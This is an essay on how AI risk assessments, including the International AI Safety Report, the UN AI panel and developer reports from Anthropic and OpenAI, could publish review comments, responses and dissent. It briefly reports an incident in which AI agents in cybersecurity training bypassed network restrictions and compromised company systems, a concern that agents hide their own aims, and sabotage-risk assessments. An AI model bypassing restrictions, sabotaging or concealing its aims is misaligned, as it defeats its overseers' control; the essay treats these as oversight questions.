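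That leaves limits on the length or number of comments. Both protect authors directly, but a limit on number does the most harm to thorough reviewers, and a campaign can get round it by recruiting more people. A word limit on each comment seems less harmful, if reviewers can attach supporting material that the authors need not answer line by line. Another option is to let people send as many comments as they like but ask anyone who sends more than, say, 20 to mark the five that matter most, which the authors would answer first and in full. Sincere reviewers would lose very little, and a reviewer who had sent 1,898 comments would have to identify his most serious objections.

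## What AI risk assessments now disclose about their review

The two main international assessments of AI risk are the International AI Safety Report, which began with an AI summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), which belongs to the United Nations. Both summarise research for governments without recommending policy, much as the IPCC does for climate. Neither has promised to publish review comments and responses, or published rules that let reviewers sign themselves up. Without such rules, they are unlikely to receive an overwhelming number of comments.

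| | International AI Safety Report (2024 rules) | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Experts nominated by governments | The panel's own 40 members, who may consult outsiders informally |
| Who decides | The Chair | The members, by a method they have not explained |
| Comments and responses | Staff collate the comments, with no promise to publish them | No promise to publish any |
| How dissent appears | In a footnote or appendix, if a reviewer wants one | In a general disclaimer |

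### The International AI Safety Report

The report's procedures are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document that uses the report's original name. The Chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appoints a writing group and some senior advisers. An Expert Advisory Panel gives feedback on drafts. The governments that attended the Bletchley summit nominate its members, and the UN adds one more. The Secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

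The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. He also makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and wording. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This process is closer to a National Intelligence Estimate than to an IPCC report, since one person is responsible for the text and anyone who loses the argument can add a note. But the rules don't require the note to name the dissenter or give a reason, and they don't require the Chair to reply. A note that read "One member disagreed with this paragraph" would be allowed, though almost useless to a reader.

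Only the advisory panel has this option. The writers and senior advisers know the text best, but under the rules they can't add a footnote and are only named and jointly credited as contributors. A writer who lost an argument about, say, how easily people could lose control of AI agents would be credited for a sentence they thought was wrong. Simon Robertson was in roughly that position when he complained about his IPCC chapter.

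The rules call panel members "representatives" of the nations that nominated them, so it is also unclear whether a dissenting footnote would express the expert's view or the government's.

The Secretariat has to collate the comments, so there is presumably a file containing much of what a review record needs. However, the rules don't require the authors to answer each comment in writing, and they don't mention publication. They do state that the process "should be open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality, but a description of the process wouldn't show what anyone objected to.

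The rules are better on disagreement in the wider field. They say reports should state clearly where experts agree, and acknowledge where and why they don't. For a minister with little time, a good paragraph on why researchers disagree is probably more useful than a footnote from one panel member. The weakness is that the panel members whose views prevailed also write the description of the wider disagreement.

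It isn't clear how far these rules still apply. They covered only the first report, in two versions planned for 2024, and called for a review of the procedures before any further report. A second report came out in 2026. The UK government's web page for the rules, last updated in July 2025 to change the list of panel members, still says that the report can note dissenting views. This suggests the option survived, but a panel member who wanted to use it would be wise to confirm that it still applies.

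Anyone can check whether members have used the option by searching the footnotes and appendices of each edition for a differing view. Finding none would not show that anyone had suppressed dissent. The members may have agreed, the Chair may have changed the text until the doubters could accept it, or those who still disagreed may have decided that a footnote wasn't worth the trouble. The missing comment file is no better as evidence, since an organisation can answer every comment well and still keep the comments private out of habit.

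### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and in February 2026 appointed its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their views are at least formally their own.

In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments in the General Assembly couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution. He contrasts the panel with the IPCC, whose member governments decide its procedures in plenary. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the procedures themselves.

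UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the panel's first meeting in March 2026 that it had only a few months to establish its working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

In its July preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes three months of work, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The panel leaves wider consultation with outside experts for later. Reviewers normally have more than three months in total to comment on an IPCC volume, since the minimum periods for its two main review rounds add up to 14 weeks.

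The hurry led to small errors. The reference list includes several works twice, among them the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In the disclaimer at the front, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where they presumably meant "unanimous". The slip is unfortunate in a sentence about how far the members agree, and an outside reader would probably have caught it.

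The rest of the disclaimer says that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that none of them "is expected to endorse every single point". That is reasonable for 40 people and a report this broad. But the wording covers both a member with a quibble about translation software and one who rejects a central finding, so a reader can't tell which kind of reservation the members had, if any.

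Loose wording makes this worse. According to the report, the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One member could put the chance at 1% and another at 50%, and both could accept that sentence. Sherman Kent's phrase "serious possibility" was vague in the same way.

The panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and it does some of this. In a section on gaps in the evidence, it says that forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy diverge because of different assumptions about adoption and how many new tasks will appear, which tells readers what to look at when two forecasts conflict. It also says there that current research allows no clear conclusion about jobs. But these passages describe the state of the research, and two members who disagreed strongly about which forecast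 to believe could both sign them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't have governments approve its text line by line, as the IPCC does with its summaries. The panel's *FAQ* says that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and in the July report the panel claims full discretion over the content. If this holds in practice, the panel has avoided the stage of the IPCC's process that outsiders find hardest to follow. Governments do have some influence over what the panel studies. It can choose its own topics for short papers called thematic briefs, but it also "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

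The July report is fairly open about who helped with the text, naming three people from the United Nations University who gave editing and drafting support and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies. A note explains that the drafting staff answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration, which seems sensible. Without the drafts, though, outsiders cannot tell how much of the wording came from the members and how much from the staff.

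### The first thematic brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September 2026. According to the web page that introduces it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief is about an incident between May and July. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

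The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates, with the earlier versions listed below them. This is a small step towards a review record. If the panel keeps this promise, readers can compare versions to see which sentences changed, but not who objected or why the panel agreed.

The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also doesn't show whether the members were divided. It attributes two views to "the Panel". The "default interpretation" of the incident is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The "more insidious" worry is that agents may pick up their own aims from the way developers now train them, and hide what they are doing. Both can be true, but a member who leaned towards the first would want better security,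 while one who leaned towards the second would doubt that better security is enough.

It also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It would be good to know whether all 40 members accepted this strong conclusion and whether anybody suggested a milder verb.

The panel's best excuse is that it had to work quickly. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and this one came out about two months after the incident, in time for the gathering of world leaders in New York. With fourteen weeks of review, it would have missed that meeting. There was clearly no time for a full IPCC procedure, but there might have been time for a short review by a few named outsiders.

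### The criticism from Umeå

On 8 July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique of the UN Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report, one day after the Geneva meeting for which the panel had prepared it. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not shown how it stays independent of industry or governments. They also complain that the panel presents a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document disagreement. They add that they have no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity.

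They overstate the disclaimer by quoting it as saying that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members had reservations. The panel wrote only that nobody is expected to endorse everything. The complaint still holds, because readers can't see which points members had reservations about.

Two of the critics' objections would make good review comments. One is that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. The critics' example is the estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. The July report puts the doubling time at four to seven months for certain software tasks, and its references on the subject include work by METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems. The panel might reply that METR isn't a developer,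 and the critics might answer that METR depends on developers for access to their models. A record of such an exchange would help readers decide how far to trust the estimate.

They also object that the report gives the most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the harms of existing systems in less depth. They say this reflects the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. I don't think they have proven this, since the report's findings also cover health, education, jobs, human rights and child safety. But the critics are right that nobody can settle the question without knowing how the panel chose and ranked its topics.

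They end with five requests, which the panel's own documents meet only in part:

| Request | What the panel's documents offer |
|---|---|
| A published method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and handling minority positions | A statement that the report reflects broad consensus |
| Meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence submissions and responses to expert feedback | The number of meetings, and a promise to list earlier versions of the brief |
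| Competing views set out with the basis for each, in calibrated language | Some open questions and conflicting forecasts |
| Members' declarations of interest, donors' amounts and conditions, and a committee on conflicts of interest | A duty on members to disclose their interests, and the donors' names |
| Pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat | A statement that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work |

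The second request covers both responses to expert feedback and records of deliberation. The IPCC already publishes such responses, but records of deliberation are more like the Federal Reserve's transcripts, and publishing them carries the same risk to candour. The panel could reasonably publish its responses and keep its discussions private.

The critics prefer the European Medicines Agency's way of disclosing members' interests to the IPCC's. The agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them. The critics are probably right for this panel, because Oweke counts four of its 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. To judge how the panel treated evidence from those companies, a reader needs to know who the four are and what they own.

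The critics disclose connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The website that published the critique has received money from the Omidyar Network, which also funds the panel.

The panel's September press release doesn't mention the criticism. It repeats that the secretariat doesn't direct the science and that the UN doesn't review or approve the findings, which partly answers the worry about governments filtering the text. But the same sentences are in the FAQ, which the panel seems to have written before the July report, so they are hard to count as a reply.

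The panel still has time to adopt better rules. According to the FAQ, an "inaugural annual report" was due in July, but the panel published a preliminary one instead. It plans a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Oweke thinks the panel's choices before its first annual report will determine whether governments treat it as an authority.

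### Outside reviews of developers' reports

AI companies also assess the risks of their own systems, and in a few cases they have published an outsider's review of the assessment. In these cases they were more open than an international panel, at least about what the reviewers thought, even though companies have an obvious interest in the result.

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage human efforts in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It released two reviews with the report, one by an internal team and one by METR. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument for it.

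A disclaimer about broad consensus would have hidden that difference. If a reviewer accepts a conclusion for reasons other than the authors', it may still hold even if the authors' argument fails, but the next report, which reuses that argument for a more capable model, may deserve less trust.

OpenAI came closer to the IPCC's format in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It had studied how dangerous somebody could make them with further training, and had asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. In the technical document it published with the models, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the reviewers. It acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

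OpenAI also listed the three urgent recommendations it had declined, with a reason for each. One was to drop a test on troubleshooting laboratory work because it might give false reassurance. OpenAI acknowledged the test's limitations but kept it, saying that removing it would leave a substantial gap. Under the classes used for the IPCC comments, this is "rejected with a reason", and a biologist could judge whether the reason is sound.

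That leaves eight less urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down without listing its reasons. They may have been trivial. If any was a substantive objection, it would count as suppressed dissent by the definition used here, but readers can't tell without seeing the recommendations. OpenAI also summarised the reviewers' points in its own words, whereas the IPCC prints each comment as the reviewer wrote it.

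Unlike IPCC reviews, these reviews depend on the company's cooperation. The company picks the reviewers and decides what confidential material to show them. A group like METR also needs access to the next model, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. But it can publish on its own website and has a reputation to protect. METR later published its own summary of its review for OpenAI, so outsiders can compare its account with the company's.

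## Designing a review record for AI risk assessments

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided how much of their reviews to publish. An international panel would have to agree on rules, preferably before the first draft goes out, because reviewers need to know what will happen to their comments. It could copy the IPCC's rules, but AI differs from climate in three relevant ways.

AI assessments have to come out faster than the IPCC's. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that an IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years. For AI, it proposes two separate reports. Governments would help write a slow, broad one under the UN, while independent academics would control a narrower one on the most advanced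 systems, published at least once a year. A yearly cycle leaves less time for review, but it lets a reviewer who loses an argument try again in twelve months instead of waiting years, as IPCC reviewers do.

Companies also hold much of the evidence. If IPCC authors reject a comment because the published literature doesn't support it, the reviewer can read that literature. In an AI risk assessment, the evidence may be on a company's server, where the reviewer can't see it. METR faced this problem when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders couldn't see, which can make a report impossible to check even when nothing is redacted.

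Finally, a good review comment can be dangerous to publish. If a reviewer explains exactly how a model got past its safeguards, an attacker can use the explanation as instructions, a risk that doesn't arise when a reviewer explains why a rainfall estimate is wrong.

### Who may comment

Organisers who invite all the reviewers keep the number of comments down, but they also choose their own critics. Open registration brings in people the organisers had never heard of, but it risks attracting too many comments to handle.

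A panel could recruit some reviewers and also put out an open call. Palutikof and colleagues suggest recruiting a small group for each chapter at the start. These reviewers, who might be paid, would read every draft in full and be named on the chapter's title page. Specialists could review the sections they know best, which should help with the neglected second halves of chapters.

An email is not enough to recruit reviewers from more countries. Before the review of an IPCC special report on land, a free online course taught people in Africa how to write useful comments. About 16% of the report's expert reviewers registered under an African country, and Palutikof and colleagues cite an evaluation that attributes roughly half of those registrations to the course.

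Employees of the assessed companies should be able to comment, since they may be the only people who know whether a description of their system is right. The rules on who writes the report could be stricter. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the Oxford initiative while the UN was still designing its panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended barring people with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee and allowing at most three people with industry ties in each working group.

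### Whether to print names

Palutikof and colleagues want IPCC reviewers to keep signing their comments, partly to guard against campaigns by climate deniers. They also describe a compromise in which authors see unsigned comments during the review and everyone learns the names at the end. This might stop authors from deferring to famous reviewers, but it wouldn't reassure a young researcher worried about a future employer, because the employer could still see the names after the review.

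The US National Academies, which produce expert reports for the American government and others, keep reviewers anonymous to the authors until the finished report, which thanks them by name. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, the drafts and review documents stay permanently confidential, so the public can't see what the reviewers thought of the report.

An AI panel would probably do better to publish every comment with the reviewer's field, type of employer and declared interests, and let individuals choose whether to add their names. Staff would check identities privately. Companies and governments that comment officially would have to sign. Some unnamed reviewers might still be identifiable, but the panel would lose fewer of the experts who refuse to review under their own names.

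### Which comments get their own answer

*IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) received replies from 152 of the 234 authors and review editors invited. Asked how to improve the reviews, many respondents called the duty to answer every comment a significant burden. A lead author from South America recalled days during the pandemic when carrying on had seemed impossible, "especially answering the reviewers' comments". Others defended the duty, saying it makes the reports more robust and the process transparent.

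Some of the burden came from bad tools. Authors worked on separate copies of a spreadsheet that someone then had to merge, and sometimes two people answered the same comment by accident. Answers to first-draft comments also went out of date as the text changed. Respondents suggested dropping those answers, skipping editorial comments, or writing standard replies to common points. In several chapters, authors had tried entering a quick "Accepted" or "Rejected" and explaining later, but it was sometimes hard to get them to come back and finish. AI risk assessments should not copy this practice, because a review record is supposed to show why a comment was rejected.

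For a yearly AI report, one full round of comments on a nearly complete draft seems realistic. The authors would give a reason in reply to every substantive comment, and comments could share a reply if it covered the point each one made. The authors would record spelling corrections without replying to them, and reviewers could complain if a real objection had been misfiled as editorial.

Dropping a review round can let errors through. Nobody pointed out the contradiction in the IPCC's Himalayan glacier section until the second round. Giving reviewers a week to compare the final text with their own comments would partly make up for the missing round.

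### How long the answers take

Reviewers of Working Group II's first draft for the Fifth Assessment sent about 35 comments each. If 150 people reviewed an AI assessment at the same rate, they would send 5,250. In the four IPCC chapters that Palutikof and colleagues classified, about 30% of comments were minor or about style. Connors and colleagues give no figure for the time an answer takes, so the times here are assumptions: 2 minutes for a minor or stylistic comment and 15 minutes for any other. The total is then

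5,250 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 15) ÷ 60 ≈ 971 hours.

This is about 28 weeks of full-time work for one person, or 24 hours for each member of a 40-person panel. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Hours |
|---|---|
| None | 971 |
| Substantive comments take 5 minutes | 359 |
| Substantive comments take 30 minutes | 1,890 |
| Substantive comments take an hour | 3,728 |
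| Authors don't answer minor or stylistic comments | 919 |
| A quarter of substantive comments repeat a point, and each repeat takes 2 minutes | 772 |
| 50 reviewers instead of 150 | 324 |
| 10 reviewers, for a short brief | 65 |

Skipping minor comments, a popular suggestion in the survey, reduces the time needed by only about 5%, while grouping repeated points reduces it by about 20%. Almost all the work comes from difficult comments, in which a reviewer cites papers or test results that somebody has to read.

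The same assumptions give about 13,800 hours for Working Group I's Sixth Assessment report, which drew 74,849 comments in its two main rounds. That is about 70 hours for each of the 198 authors. The authors complained bitterly, although 70 hours spread over several years seems bearable, so either 15 minutes is too low or a few people in each chapter did most of the work. The survey partly supports the second explanation, since respondents described an unequal workload that got worse as colleagues dropped out. A panel would be wise to allow 30 minutes per substantive comment and to hire staff to sort and track the answers.

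### Who checks the answers

The people who write a report shouldn't choose who checks their responses to reviewers. For the InterAcademy Council's own studies, the Council's co-chairs, not the panel that wrote the draft, appoint the reviewers and two monitors to oversee the review. The National Academies also put someone in charge of making sure the authors considered every comment carefully, and print that person's name. But readers can't see the comments, so they have to trust that this was done.

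An AI panel could ask an outside body to appoint its monitors. One candidate is the International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies worldwide. Pouget and colleagues considered it as a host for the yearly report and rated it strong on independence, but noted that its project-by-project funding could weaken that independence.

Monitors could check the answers to all 3,675 substantive comments in about 184 hours, at three minutes each. They wouldn't need the power to change the text. Being able to write "no reason given" beside an answer in the published record might be enough. The National Academies tell reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings, and monitors could follow the same rule. Monitors could also list the sections that drew few comments, as Working Group I asked its review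 editors to do for the Sixth Assessment.

### When the record appears

The best time to publish the comments and responses for a yearly report is probably the day the report comes out. Publishing comments during the review would let reviewers build on each other's points, but it would also give campaigners an audience while the text could still change. If the panel waited months after the report's release, work on the next edition would already have begun.

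Companies have shown that simultaneous release is possible on a small scale. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out with two reviews. Corrections can also be quick. METR (2026) published both its original review of the February report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated, and promised another review if any changes materially affected its opinions.

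A brief that a panel writes in a few weeks needs a lighter review process, perhaps with ten reviewers and a review record published within a month of the brief. Morse and colleagues proposed that working groups first release their reports as public preliminary drafts, which would give reviewers a text to comment on.

The record's format also matters. Palutikof and colleagues recommend a searchable database in which a reader can follow one reviewer's comments through each draft. They also suggest putting the record beside the chapter it concerns. Readers would then not have to search for a sentence whose page number has changed.

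### What to withhold, and who decides

A panel has good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, genuine trade secrets, and the names of reviewers who don't want to sign. But the people who know most about a secret often benefit from keeping it. A company may call an embarrassing test result a trade secret, and an author may claim that publishing a strong objection would create a security risk.

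Security specialists, perhaps from a government AI institute, could decide about attack details, and an independent person with access to both versions could decide about trade secrets. Neither the authors nor the company would have the final say.

Anthropic allowed a similar check in 2025 when it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its sabotage report. METR (2025) concluded that the stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. This kind of review is useful, although METR could only give an opinion.

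The serious objection to taking the decision away from companies is that they can stop sharing evidence. A panel that cannot legally demand data therefore has to agree on which categories of information are secret before any evidence arrives. If a company refuses to share data, the panel can report that it asked and did not get it. Pouget and colleagues suggest another route, in which trusted intermediaries collect information from companies and filter, aggregate or anonymise it before publication. This could work well for figures on how people use AI, but less well for reviewers' objections, because aggregation would hide a point about one flawed test.

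The record should mark every redaction and list its category, the number of words removed, who approved it, when it will be reviewed again, and a plain summary of the redacted point. Even if the details of an attack must stay hidden, the record can almost always show that someone objected. Author responses should also indicate where they rely on private evidence, as METR tries to do in its reviews.

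### Signed minority statements

Morse and colleagues wanted a council of 40 governments to approve the UN panel's yearly report. Any government on the council could have added a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would have taken a two-thirds vote. Separate councils for industry and civil society could also have added footnotes, but only if their members were unanimous. The argument for this arrangement is that governments pay more attention to a report they helped shape, and that no single government could block it.

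The proposal does not provide footnotes for individual experts. Instead, the experts would follow a norm of including all credible positions, which leaves the majority to decide which positions are credible. The two-thirds rule is also risky, since governments could use it to replace a finding they disliked. Any panel that adopted it should print the experts' original sentence beside the amended one and list how each government voted.

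According to Pouget and colleagues, the Irish member of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel recorded a dissent in the 2024 interim report, expressing concern that its "general tone" was "excessively negative". The criticism may have been fair, but it doesn't point readers to a specific claim they can check.

One US commission asked for more in its *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)*, which required dissenting members to give their name and affiliation and explain why they had voted against a specific recommendation. Their statement could be no longer than one page, however many members signed it, and went into an appendix.

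An AI panel could adopt these rules for everyone who helped write the report, with two changes. It should print each minority statement next to the finding it disputes, because readers miss things in appendices. They could easily have missed the State Department's doubts about African uranium, which appeared in one. The majority should also have to reply. Lobbyists might quote a minority statement as if the experts were evenly split, but the signatures would show that it came from, say, two people out of 40.

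### One objection from start to finish

Suppose the draft of a yearly report contains the invented finding that "Model K cannot shut down a water-treatment plant without expert help," based on tests by Model K's developer. A security consultant who tests industrial control systems objects that the developer stopped each run after 50 attempts. When she let the model run longer on a copy of a plant's software, it succeeded in 3 of 20 runs. She explains how it succeeded and asks the authors to report both results or drop the word "cannot".

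Staff confirm her identity and replace her name with a number, as she prefers. The security specialists remove 41 words about her method. The company wants to hide the 50-attempt limit as a trade secret, but the independent decision-maker refuses, because the limit reveals nothing about how the company built the model and the objection makes no sense without it. The published entry looks like this:

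| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Draft, section 4, line 212 |
| Reviewer | No. 87, industrial security consultant, no declared interest in an AI company |
| Review comment | "The developer stopped each run after 50 attempts. [41 words removed: attack method. Next check in 12 months. Summary: the reviewer allowed more attempts and gave no expert help.] The model succeeded in 3 of my 20 runs. Report both results or drop 'cannot'." |
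| Author response | "Accepted in part. We now write 'did not do so in the developer's tests' and state the limit. We omit the three successes because nobody has repeated them." |
| Monitors' note | "Reason given." |
| Minority statement | Two authors would have reported the successes. "Nobody outside the company has repeated the developer's tests either." |
| Majority reply | "The developer gave us full logs. The reviewer gave us a summary." |

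Readers can now see that the authors disagree about how much proof to demand from a company and from its critic. The consultant can send her logs in time for the next edition, or the panel can ask a government institute to repeat both tests. Readers still can't judge her method, so they have to trust the security specialists' statement that she gave the model no expert help.

If the consultant had worked for the company, she might never have sent the comment, and no rule about answers or redactions would have helped with that.

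### A trial of publication

A panel could test the effect of publishing review records by publishing them for only some chapters. It would pair chapters on similar subjects and randomly choose one from each pair to have a public record. Authors and reviewers would know the choice before anyone commented. Every chapter would follow the same rules on answers, names and monitors, and the panel would keep all the comments.

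The private records would have to stay private permanently, with access only for the monitors and the researchers running the trial. Promising only to delay publication would spoil the comparison, as the Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest. Recruited reviewers should be assigned at random to chapters within their field. Open registrants would choose their own chapters, and if campaigners mostly chose the public ones, that would also be a finding.

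Two people who didn't know which chapters were public would then classify the comments and responses. They should use only a few categories, since Palutikof and colleagues' coders couldn't agree when they used ten. If publication exposes dissent, the public chapters should have more substantive objections per page and more rejections with checkable reasons. If publication invites strategic commenting, those chapters should have more near-duplicates and more requests that would benefit the commenter's employer. Both could happen, and the panel would then have to decide whether getting more reasons justified dealing with more strategic comments.

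Comments alone can't show whether publication discouraged anyone from objecting. The researchers would also need to count how many invited reviewers declined, and ask reviewers afterwards, in confidence, whether they had held back an objection.

One edition probably wouldn't be enough. Comments on the same chapter resemble each other because they share authors and a subject, so 5,250 comments carry much less information than 5,250 independent ones. With m comments per chapter and a correlation of ρ between comments on the same chapter, the effective number is

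5,250 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 12 chapters, m is about 437. If ρ is 0.05, which is a guess, the effective number of comments is only about 230. The trial could then reliably detect a change in the share of comments with a well-reasoned answer from 50% to roughly 70%, but not to 55%. Careful pairing would help a little. Repeating the trial over three yearly editions would reduce the detectable difference to about 11 percentage points, if the editions were independent. The IPCC would need about 20 years to produce three editions, so an AI panel is much better placed to run this experiment.
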